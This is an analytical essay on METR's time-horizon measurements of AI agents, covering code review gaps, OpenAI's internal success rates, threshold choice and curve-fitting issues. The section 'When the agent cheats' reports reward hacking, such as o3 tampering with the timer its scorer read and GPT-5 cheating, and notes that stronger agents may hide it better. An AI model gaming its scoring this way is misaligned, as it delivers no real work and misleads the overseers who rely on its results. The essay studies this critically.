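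This defence holds only if the gap between test tasks and real ones stays about the same size. If horizons on the suite double three times while the gap widens from tenfold to twentyfold, horizons on real work double only twice, so their doubling time is 1.5 times the one on the graph. One reader of Witkin's article asked critics to predict how far METR's results would fail to carry over to real work, so that others could check the predictions. Resolving the dispute requires measuring the gap and whether it grows.

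### Code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automatic scores with the judgement of people who know the code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, a research update from August 2025, it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which took experienced developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff read the passing code and found that none of it could be merged into the project's main code as it stood. It typically had too few tests of its own, gaps in the documentation, or formatting and quality that the project would not accept.

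The agent's success rate would be 38 percent by automatic scoring and zero by a strict reviewer's standard, but neither figure measures how much of the work the agent did. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to make the passing code acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task takes. The agent therefore saved up to two thirds of the labour on those tasks, less the time needed to read and understand its code. Eighteen tasks are too few to give precise rates, and the model was already several months old.

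The second comparison was larger and used newer agents. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. They decided whether to merge each change and gave the main reason for each rejection. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

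METR also gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so an agent whose changes maintainers accept 34 percent of the time scores 50 percent. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their automatic scores on average. They also rose nearly ten percentage points a year more slowly, though METR was less sure of this difference.

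On a shallow success curve, 24 points make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 passes half the time on tasks that take people 289 minutes. If a stricter reviewer lowered its success rate by 24 points at every length, its new horizon would be the length at which it now passes 74 percent of the time. The log-odds of 74 percent are 1.05, so

log₂(t) = (3.31 − 1.05) / 0.405 = 5.6

and t is about 48 minutes, a sixth of the published horizon.

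This is probably too harsh a judgment of METR's own suite. In a cybersecurity puzzle, for example, the agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't, and no maintainer could reject the answer for poor style. The difference between automatic and human scores should be largest for tasks whose results other people will have to read and maintain, as in most professional programming. It would shrink if the agents could respond to objections. Human contributors normally revise their code after a review, while the agents in the study had one attempt, and METR limits its conclusion to agents that get no further prompting or feedback.

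### When the agent cheats

The agents in the code reviews had at least tried to solve the problem, but sometimes an agent passes by tampering with the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program faster and instead altered the clock that the scoring program read. o3 did something similar in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning research tasks, and in fewer than 1 percent of its runs on HCAST. One difference is that the agent could see the scoring code on the RE-Bench tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records many cases of cheating by GPT-5, which METR found later that summer with the help of another AI system that read the model's reasoning.

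METR can find cheating runs, but it then has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if METR drops the four runs, and 70 percent if a pass is a pass. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, the same choice changed the horizon by a factor of more than 20:

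| Runs in which the agent cheated | Success rate in the ten-run example | 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 50% | about 71 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. The two larger ones are far above the suite's 16-hour limit. The numbers differ so much because the success curve is shallow and the suite has few long tasks. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours passes half of the 11.3-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours passes about 86 percent of them. A moderate number of disputed runs on the longest tasks can account for that difference.

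Counting cheating runs as successes is not useful, since a user who wants a faster program gains nothing when the agent tampers with the timer. Leaving the runs out and counting them as failures are both defensible. Leaving them out assumes that the agent, had it not cheated, would have passed as often as it did in its honest runs, which is too generous if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could never have done those tasks honestly, which is too strict if it cheats whenever cheating is easier. To find out, METR would have to run the same tasks with the loopholes closed. But for someone who wants to know what the agent will deliver when nobody is checking closely, a cheating run is a failure even if the agent could have done the task honestly.

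More capable agents may also leave fewer traces when they cheat. METR's reviewers can reclassify only the cheating they notice, and every unnoticed case counts as a pass. The error would then grow from one model to the next, which would change the estimated doubling time.

### Tasks without a quick verdict

Since automatic scoring excludes work that calls for judgement, METR has begun to test such work separately. In September 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) evaluated it on five tasks over ten working days. One task was a dataset of rated conceptual arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation but could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

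The November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested agents on tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, agents designed new evaluations of AI models, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The gap on such tasks seems to be narrowing. A year earlier, METR judged the models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", but it judges those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America reports both this verdict and the finding that the designs are not useful, without explaining how both can be true. Plausibly, the bar marks competent work, while a useful evaluation must also be one that METR would want to run. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a less favourable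 account, in which no model cleared the bar.

In the same update, the best agents did far better on verifiable tasks than they had before. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a system can complete a week of well-defined programming but cannot yet design a test that a specialist would use, that is a strong argument against treating one result as a proxy for the other.

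However, nobody can add a second line for judgement tasks to METR's graph. The verdicts "below the bar" and "above the bar" are not measured in hours, and a handful of tasks scored by one organisation's staff would give a very uncertain trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that are hard to verify to remain difficult to establish. This is partly because the time an expert spends on a philosophical argument is a poor guide to its quality, and partly because experts disagree, so even an excellent agent would not agree with all of them.

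### Success rates at OpenAI

The most direct evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies, where researchers now delegate much of their work to agents. OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026 and updated them in November. They cover its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier reads each session, judges whether the agent did what the researcher asked, and estimates how long a person would have needed. In the September figures, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

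From March to October, unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

These averages combine very different rates for different kinds of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for serving code. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments for training and testing models. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69 percent for communication, 58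 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure between August and October.

These differences only partly match how easy the work is to check. Agents do worst at code that serves models, which is in principle among the easiest work in the company to check, because the code either returns the right output fast enough or it doesn't. Launching a training run also has a definite result, and agents succeed at it only 35 percent of the time. A more likely obstacle in these cases is that the work depends on a large body of connected code and systems that no short instruction describes. METR's tasks avoid this by being self-contained.

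### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares such figures with the time-horizon graph, using OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use.

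Naam then estimates the horizon that the graph implies. METR has not published reliable horizons for the newest models, so he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The implied horizon is nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

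Some of the 33-fold gap comes from Naam's extrapolation, which uses a rule of thumb. The longest measured 80 percent horizon on METR's chart in Naam's article is four hours, or 15 times 16 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. That comparison understates the gap, because the model came out months before October.

The success rate matters as well. OpenAI's two averages are enough for a rough estimate of the 50 percent horizon. If the tasks in each group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the typical lengths are about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one. They fell by 0.46 over that doubling, and they reach zero about a third of a doubling below the shorter length, at roughly 2 hours 15 minutes. The same calculation for March, and for 80 percent, gives:

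| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which agrees with the working week that Faisal reports. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interest in AI safety. If both figures refer to 50 percent success, as METR's horizons usually do, the gap is 13 to 18 times, about half of Naam's gap at 80 percent. It is smaller because OpenAI's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than METR's curves do for recent models.

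The table only partly supports Naam's claim that the gap is growing rapidly. The implied 80 percent horizon hardly moved between March and October, which agrees with his finding that it grew much more slowly than forecast. But over the same period the 50 percent horizon doubled every five months, close to the roughly four months in recent estimates for METR's graph. All these numbers are rough because they rest on two rounded percentages, and both 80 percent horizons and the March 50 percent horizon lie outside the range of task lengths those percentages cover. Still, the 50 percent horizon, which METR reports first, seems to have grown at a similar pace in real work at OpenAI, though at a much lower level.

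Google's nine minutes permit no such check on the rate, because the company has published only one period.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Some of the gap may exist because the two scales measure different people's time. Contractors who were new to METR's code needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of a researcher who knows the company's code, its two hours could equal 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, and the gap at 50 percent could disappear. At 80 percent, the same correction would still leave a gap of 2 to 7 times. But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take and doesn't specify how familiar that person is with the work. The range of 5 to 18 also comes from only four small code changes, and newcomers' disadvantage may be smaller on longer tasks.

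The choice of what to delegate also affects the figures. METR gives every agent the same tasks, while OpenAI measured success only on the tasks its researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may reflect a change in these choices. The direction of the bias is unclear. If researchers delegate only what they expect to work, the success rate will overstate the agents' ability. But researchers who can run many agents at once may hand over tasks that are unlikely to succeed, because a failed attempt takes little of their attention. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. And if people give better agents harder problems of the same length, the success rate will understate the progress.

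Ambiguous requests are probably a smaller factor. A METR task states what counts as success, while a colleague's request often leaves that open. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove the effect of this ambiguity, and he reports that his overall conclusions change little when he varies it. Someone who wants to know the agent's ability should remove the unclear requests, but an employer who wants to know how much work agents will take over should leave them in, since they are a large part of work. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly argues that workplace tasks run into one another and that it may not even be clear which task needs doing.

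The classifier can also introduce errors. A benchmark uses a fixed scoring program, but here an AI reads each session and judges the outcome. As the maintainers' reviews showed, work can look finished without being acceptable. TechRadar, citing OpenAI's update, reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier missed such mistakes, the true success rate was lower than the measured one. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the rate, but the omitted sessions probably include much of the work that is hardest to judge.

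No single explanation accounts for all the data. Familiarity with the code could explain most of the gap at 50 percent, but only if the classifier estimates how long a task would take someone who already knows the code. It does not explain why agents are so much less reliable on short real tasks than on short tasks in METR's suite. A more likely reason is that some real tasks of any length depend on information the agent doesn't have, so agents fail even 15-minute tasks fairly often. METR's suite has few such tasks because it gives the agent everything it needs. The lower results on TH2's costlier tasks also suggest this explanation.

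People who work with the agents find them useful despite their low rate of unaided success. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Some of this may be enthusiasm, and the questions were hypothetical, but the answers fit METR's report on research at Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and not from agents working alone. A success rate for unaided work, on a benchmark or in a company, leaves out most of that speed-up.

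### Why ten-minute jobs remain

Anson Ho of Epoch AI had raised a simpler version of the problem in a May 2025 essay, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* If the best agents could complete hour-long tasks half the time, they should have been able to do nearly all ten-minute tasks, but people were still doing most of their ten-minute tasks themselves. Ho gives three reasons. Horizons differ widely between fields, and METR's are for software tasks. Many uses need a success rate far above 50 percent. And the tasks in a job are bundled together, so it is hard to hand one over without its context.

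OpenAI's data can be used to quantify the last two reasons in the field where agents are strongest. The line through its October averages implies a success rate of about 85 percent on ten-minute tasks. If a researcher spends three minutes writing the request and three minutes checking the result, then does the task personally when the agent fails, the expected time is 3 + 3 + 0.15 × 10 = 7.5 minutes, against ten minutes without the agent. Delegation therefore saves a quarter of the time, but it saves nothing if checking takes five and a half minutes. For a four-hour task, the success rate is only about 41 percent, but the same few minutes of explaining could save hours if the researcher can quickly tell whether the result is right.

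Short jobs are therefore not the natural place to start automating, even though agents fail them least often. Explaining a task and checking the result take nearly the same time whatever the task's length, so they take up most of a ten-minute task and little of a long one. This is also why METR and its critics emphasize verifiable tasks. A scoring program removes the work of checking, but real users seldom have one. Bundling adds to the work of explaining, because someone has to write down context that the next colleague already knows. When agents can find that context in the company's files and messages, explaining will take less time without any change in their horizon on METR's suite.

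## The 50 and 80 percent thresholds and the fitted curve

Whether delegating a task saves time depends on how often the agent succeeds. METR's main figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. Both come from the same success curve, so any assumption used to fit the curve affects both, often in opposite directions.

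### Why METR chose 50 percent

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains that METR made 50 percent its main threshold because that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. The success curve is steepest in the middle, so a small error in the success rate there corresponds to a small error in task length. On Claude Opus 4.5's curve, overstating the success rate by two percentage points makes the 50 percent horizon 15 percent too long, the 80 percent horizon 23 percent too long, and the 99 percent horizon nearly seven times too long. Success rates vary less by chance near 99 percent, which partly offsets this greater sensitivity. But if METR estimated each horizon only from tasks near the relevant length, it would still need about 25 times as many independent runs to locate the 99 percent horizon as precisely as the 50 percent horizon.

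Faulty tasks also make a 99 percent horizon hard to measure. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken or unfair. If 2 percent were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, so every agent's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

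The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. In the version of the 2025 paper that Ord used, their doubling times were 212 and 213 days. This supports using the 50 percent horizon to track progress, but not as a standard for handing over work, a use Kwa's note warns against.

### Half of the runs or half of the tasks

An agent can reach a 50 percent success rate by having an even chance on every task, or by always passing half of the tasks and always failing the rest. METR says agents are somewhere in between. For example, the GPT-5 agent always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third.

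Nguyen and Fithian checked this by counting the pairings of an AI system and a task in which every run had the same result. If the runs were independent and the success curve gave the right probability for each task, about 60 percent of the pairings should have been unanimous. That figure is high because most tasks are much shorter or much longer than a given system's horizon. Six runs agree about 74 percent of the time if each has a 95 percent chance of success, but only 3 percent of the time if each has a 50 percent chance. In METR's data, 83 percent of the pairings were unanimous. Seeing an agent attempt a task therefore makes its success on that task far more predictable than the curve suggests.

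This limits the value of trying again. If an agent had an even chance on every task, three attempts would give it at least one success 87.5 percent of the time. Suppose instead that, as in the GPT-5 pattern, it has an even chance only on the middle third of the tasks. Three attempts then raise its success rate from 50 percent to only about 62 percent, because they don't help with the tasks it always fails. But users who give an agent similar work every day can learn what it is good at and delegate only that, with a success rate well above 50 percent.

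It also means METR learns less from repeated runs than their number suggests. Eight runs that all pass are only slightly more informative than two. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model allows for this by giving less weight to pairings with many runs.

### The ratio of the two horizons

The 80 percent horizon follows from the success curve. When the probability of success is 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. At 50 percent they are zero. With t50 and t80 for the two horizons,

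a − b · log₂(t80) = 1.386
a − b · log₂(t50) = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b · (log₂ t50 − log₂ t80) = 1.386, and therefore

t50 / t80 = 2^(1.386/b)

The intercept a cancels, so the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon depends only on the slope. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.405 on TH1, which makes the ratio 2^3.42, or 10.7. Its 50 percent horizon is 289 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 27 minutes.

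Earlier agents had steeper curves than Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4, which corresponds to a slope of 0.7. GPT-5's horizons were 137 and about 26 minutes, for a slope of about 0.58. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled and the 80 percent horizon hardly changed.

METR derives both the 50 and 80 percent horizons from a single curve with two parameters, fitted to all the results. An agent that passes a few more very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80 percent horizon even if it does equally well on the short tasks. Opus 4.5's two horizons therefore don't establish that it was better at long tasks and no better at short ones. Kwa says that the 80 percent horizon began as something of an afterthought, a check on the main result.

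### Ord's half-life

Ord's half-life model gives a simpler success curve by assuming that an agent fails at a constant rate per unit of human time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is then the same for every agent, ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1. An agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8³, or 51 percent, chance of completing all three, so its 50 percent horizon is about three times its 80 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80 percent horizon would be 93 minutes instead of 27.

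The half-life also determines the horizons at higher reliability. The 90 percent horizon is about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 80, 90 and 99 percent horizons reach any given length about one, two and four years after the 50 percent horizon does.

Ord compared the model he published in 2025 with METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that it fitted well. He found that his curve fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, with little difference overall, and he called for a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was 0.25 times its 50 percent horizon. Ord had predicted 0.32, and the difference was within the margin of error. He also considered his curve more plausible before looking at the fit, because it has one parameter and METR's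 has two.

For Opus 4.5, the two curves are far apart:

| Human time | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

Compared with Ord's prediction, METR's curve has the agent failing more short tasks and passing more long ones. Each task could still be a chain of steps because, as Ord points out, some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time, and a mixture of such tasks produces a flatter curve than any one kind would alone. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50 percent horizon over all the tasks is then just under two hours and its 80 percent horizon is 21 minutes. The ratio is 5.6, although the agent follows Ord's rule exactly on each kind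 of task. The high agreement between repeated runs also suggests that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty.

Ord's model therefore gives a reasonable explanation of why long tasks are hard, but it poorly predicts how often a recent agent will fail tasks of a given length in a varied collection. Part of the mismatch, though, comes from how METR fits its curve.

### How the slope moves both horizons

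Suppose that the data establish one fact about an agent, that it passes 71 percent of one-hour tasks, as Opus 4.5's curve implies. The horizons still depend on the slope:

| Slope b | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 h 20 min | 20 min | 25 |
| 0.405 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| 0.50 | 3 h 34 min | 31 min | 7 |
| 0.70 | 2 h 29 min | 38 min | 4 |

A flatter curve lengthens the 50 percent horizon and shortens the 80 percent one. The 50 percent horizon changes more, because for a strong agent it lies further from the tasks that determine the curve.

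METR made an error of this kind until March 2026. Its fitting program penalized the square of the slope, a common precaution against extreme estimates, but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and raised those of weak models, whose horizons lie at the short end of the suite. It also raised 80 percent horizons in general. The figures of 289 and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction.

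In METR's note explaining the correction, the statistician Alexander Barry looks for other choices that could matter as much. One is how the logistic curve treats very short tasks. The curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail them, but agents occasionally do, perhaps through carelessness or a misread instruction. The fitting method penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a failure that the curve gave a probability of one in a thousand counts ten times as much as one it gave a probability of one half. The result is a flatter curve, which gives the short failures a higher probability and lengthens the horizon.

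Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, much as in Gregory Lewis's test. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, and the ratio of the two fell from about 10 to less than 4.5, much closer to Ord's 3.1.

No task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so almost no data constrains the fitted curve at the long end. Failures on the shortest tasks can therefore shift Opus 4.6's horizon by hours, while the same failures hardly change the horizons of weaker agents.

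### Other curves and a shared slope

Barry also fitted about ten other curves to the same results. One assumed that an agent always has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing, however easy the task. Others had thicker tails than the logistic curve, gave extreme errors less weight, or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable versions differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon.

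Barry compared versions of the curve by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each version to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The version in which all agents share one slope predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian later adopted it as their baseline. For Opus 4.6, it gives horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80 percent, compared with 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes when the agent has its own slope.

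The ratio t50/t80 depends only on the slope, so if every agent has the same slope, every agent has the same ratio. The 80 percent line on METR's graph is then the 50 percent line moved down, and adds no information about any agent. This casts doubt on comparisons such as the one between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A shared slope does not prove that all agents are equally reliable for their ability, because METR has too few tasks to estimate the differences.

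### Noise in the human times

Barry was least certain about errors in the human times. He estimated that 80 percent of individual baseliners' times are within about a factor of three of a task's true human time, and that 80 percent of METR's own estimates are within a factor of four. These errors bias the ends of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded times disproportionately have times that are too high, so an agent that passes them seems able to do longer work than it can. This lengthens the strongest agents' 50 percent horizons. The errors also flatten the curve, which shortens 80 percent horizons.

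To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, refitted the curve, measured how much the horizon grew with each increase, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80 percent horizon rose by 9 percent. With the noise removed this way, four different curves gave 50 percent horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a much narrower range than before. But extrapolating to an unobserved noise level is risky, and he says the effect for the strongest models could be anywhere from nothing to a 60 percent reduction.

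This concerns the level of the newest horizons and is compatible with Ofir Reich's later finding that errors in the human times change the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

The note's estimates for recent models are:

| Source of uncertainty | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
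| Using only unpublished tasks | Little change, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | Shorter for most recent models |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter | Perhaps 20% longer |

About 15 percent of the suite is public. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excludes its gains on a few machine-learning research tasks. It passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

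All these alternatives fall within METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6. However, most of Barry's changes shorten the 50 percent horizon and many lengthen the 80 percent one, which suggests that the gap between METR's published figures is too large.

### Are the 80 percent horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the 80 percent horizons and argues that they are too long by roughly an order of magnitude. Like Nguyen and Fithian, he fitted an item-response model in which tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task almost five times as long.

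According to Moss, an 80 percent horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent passes a task of average difficulty 80 percent of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which it passes a randomly chosen task 80 percent of the time. For example, an agent might have an 80 percent chance of passing an average two-hour task, with log-odds 2 higher on easy two-hour tasks and 2 lower on hard ones. It then passes 97 percent of the easy tasks and 35 percent of the hard ones. If easy, average and hard tasks are equally common, it passes 71 percent overall. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it, because success rates cannot go above 100 percent. At 50 percent, the two effects cancel and the two horizons are equal.

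Moss prefers the marginal horizon, since a user doesn't know in advance whether a task is hard for its length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. He thinks METR's method gives roughly the typical horizon.

Kwa and Barry replied in the comments. Kwa wrote that METR's curve is closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits it to all runs on all tasks of each length, so differences in difficulty already make it flatter. For the newest model in Moss's graph, METR's 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical horizon of about 110 minutes and his marginal one of about 5. Barry agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but his own model based on it gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for the newest models. He suspected that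 Moss had overstated the differences in difficulty by including tasks whose human times METR had only estimated, so that errors in the estimates looked like differences between tasks.

Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figures typical horizons, but he still doubted that they are marginal ones. He also thought that any estimate of the 80 percent horizon from the public data would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

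Moss is right about the definition, but the evidence is against his numbers. Opus 4.6 passed 94 percent of its runs on tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour. METR's own curve for it predicts about 87 percent on half-hour tasks, so if anything the curve underestimates the agent there. Moss estimated a marginal horizon of about six minutes for the best models of a few months earlier, and progress in so short a time seems unlikely to explain the difference. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model averages over hard and easy tasks, as Moss recommends, and its success curves for the strongest systems are nearly the same as those of the shared-slope baseline.

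The choice of threshold also matters outside the benchmark. On real tasks at OpenAI, the implied 50 percent horizon grew much faster than the 80 percent one. By October it was about 8 times as long, a ratio closer to Opus 4.5's 11 than to Ord's 3.1. Any trend quoted from these data should therefore come with its threshold.

### How often people succeed

METR's human baseliners also failed many tasks, so a 50 percent success rate is not as poor as it sounds. METR fitted a success curve to their attempts, with an intercept of 2.55 and a slope of 0.39 when human time is measured in minutes. Their 50 percent horizon is therefore about 1.5 hours, which is shorter than GPT-5's. Their 80 percent horizon is about eight minutes, and their predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22 percent.

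These numbers do not show that GPT-5 was more reliable than a software engineer, because the baseliners could give up on a task. Professionals with five years' experience are unlikely to fail one in five eight-minute tasks in their normal work. Still, a 50 percent success rate on METR's tasks is more than half of what people achieved on them.

The shape of the human curve is perhaps more informative than its level. Ord points out that if people failed at a constant rate, a 50 percent success rate at 1.5 hours would imply about 6 percent at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. People may be better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The curve may instead be flat because it combines strong and weak baseliners, with the strong ones supplying most of the successes on long tasks. METR's data cannot separate the two explanations.

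A LessWrong user proposed in early 2026 to replace the fixed thresholds with a comparison to people. The new horizon is the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross. On shorter tasks the agent is more reliable than the baseliners, and on longer ones they are more reliable than the agent. Setting the two log-odds equal gives

log₂(t) = (a − a_h) / (b − b_h)

where a_h and b_h are the intercept and slope of the human curve. For GPT-5, t is about 4.5 hours, almost twice its 50 percent horizon. Over the models in the analysis, this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, against seven months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period.

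People fail long tasks too. On METR's human curve, baseliners would complete only about 3 percent of month-long tasks, so requiring an agent to complete half of them to count as human-level sets a far higher standard than people meet.

The weakness is in the denominator. When the two slopes are almost equal, the curves are nearly parallel, and a tiny change in either moves the crossing point enormously. Opus 4.5's slope of 0.405 is very close to the baseliners' 0.39. To test the measure, its proposer also calculated the crossing points for hypothetical people who complete half of all 16-hour tasks:

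| Human comparison | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners (22% at 16 hours) | 7 h 20 min | 444 billion minutes, over 800,000 years |
| Stronger people (50% at 16 hours) | 39 min | 36 min |

Changing the assumed human success rate moves Opus 4.5 from far ahead of Codex-Max to slightly behind it. The proposer warned against taking the figure of 444 billion minutes literally and called for better baselines. Even perfect baselines would not solve the problem, because the measure also depends on the agent's slope, and Barry's tests show that METR's data barely support estimating a separate slope for each agent. The 1.9-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence about the speed of progress.

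### Which threshold suits which purpose

The 50 percent threshold is best for comparing agents and following the trend because it gives the most precise estimate. The right threshold for deciding whether to delegate a task depends on how much effort it takes to check the work and how serious a failure would be.

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, and writing the request and checking the result take c hours. If the person notices every failure and then does the task themselves, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, where p is the agent's success rate. Delegation saves time when p is greater than c/T. For a four-hour task with half an hour of writing and checking, c/T is only 12.5 percent.

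If some failures slip through, the threshold rises quickly. Let u be the share of failures that nobody notices and D the hours that each of them eventually costs. Delegation then saves time when

p > 1 − (T − c) / ((1 − u)T + uD)

For the same four-hour task, with half of the failures going unnoticed:

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 84% |
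| 400 hours | 98% |

A 50 percent threshold suits work whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to see, such as a draft analysis that a colleague will rework anyway, or a program with thorough tests. Around 80 percent is reasonable when an unnoticed mistake would set work back about a week, as a subtle bug in shared code might. Kwa's figure of 98 percent or more would fit changes to a payment system without good tests.

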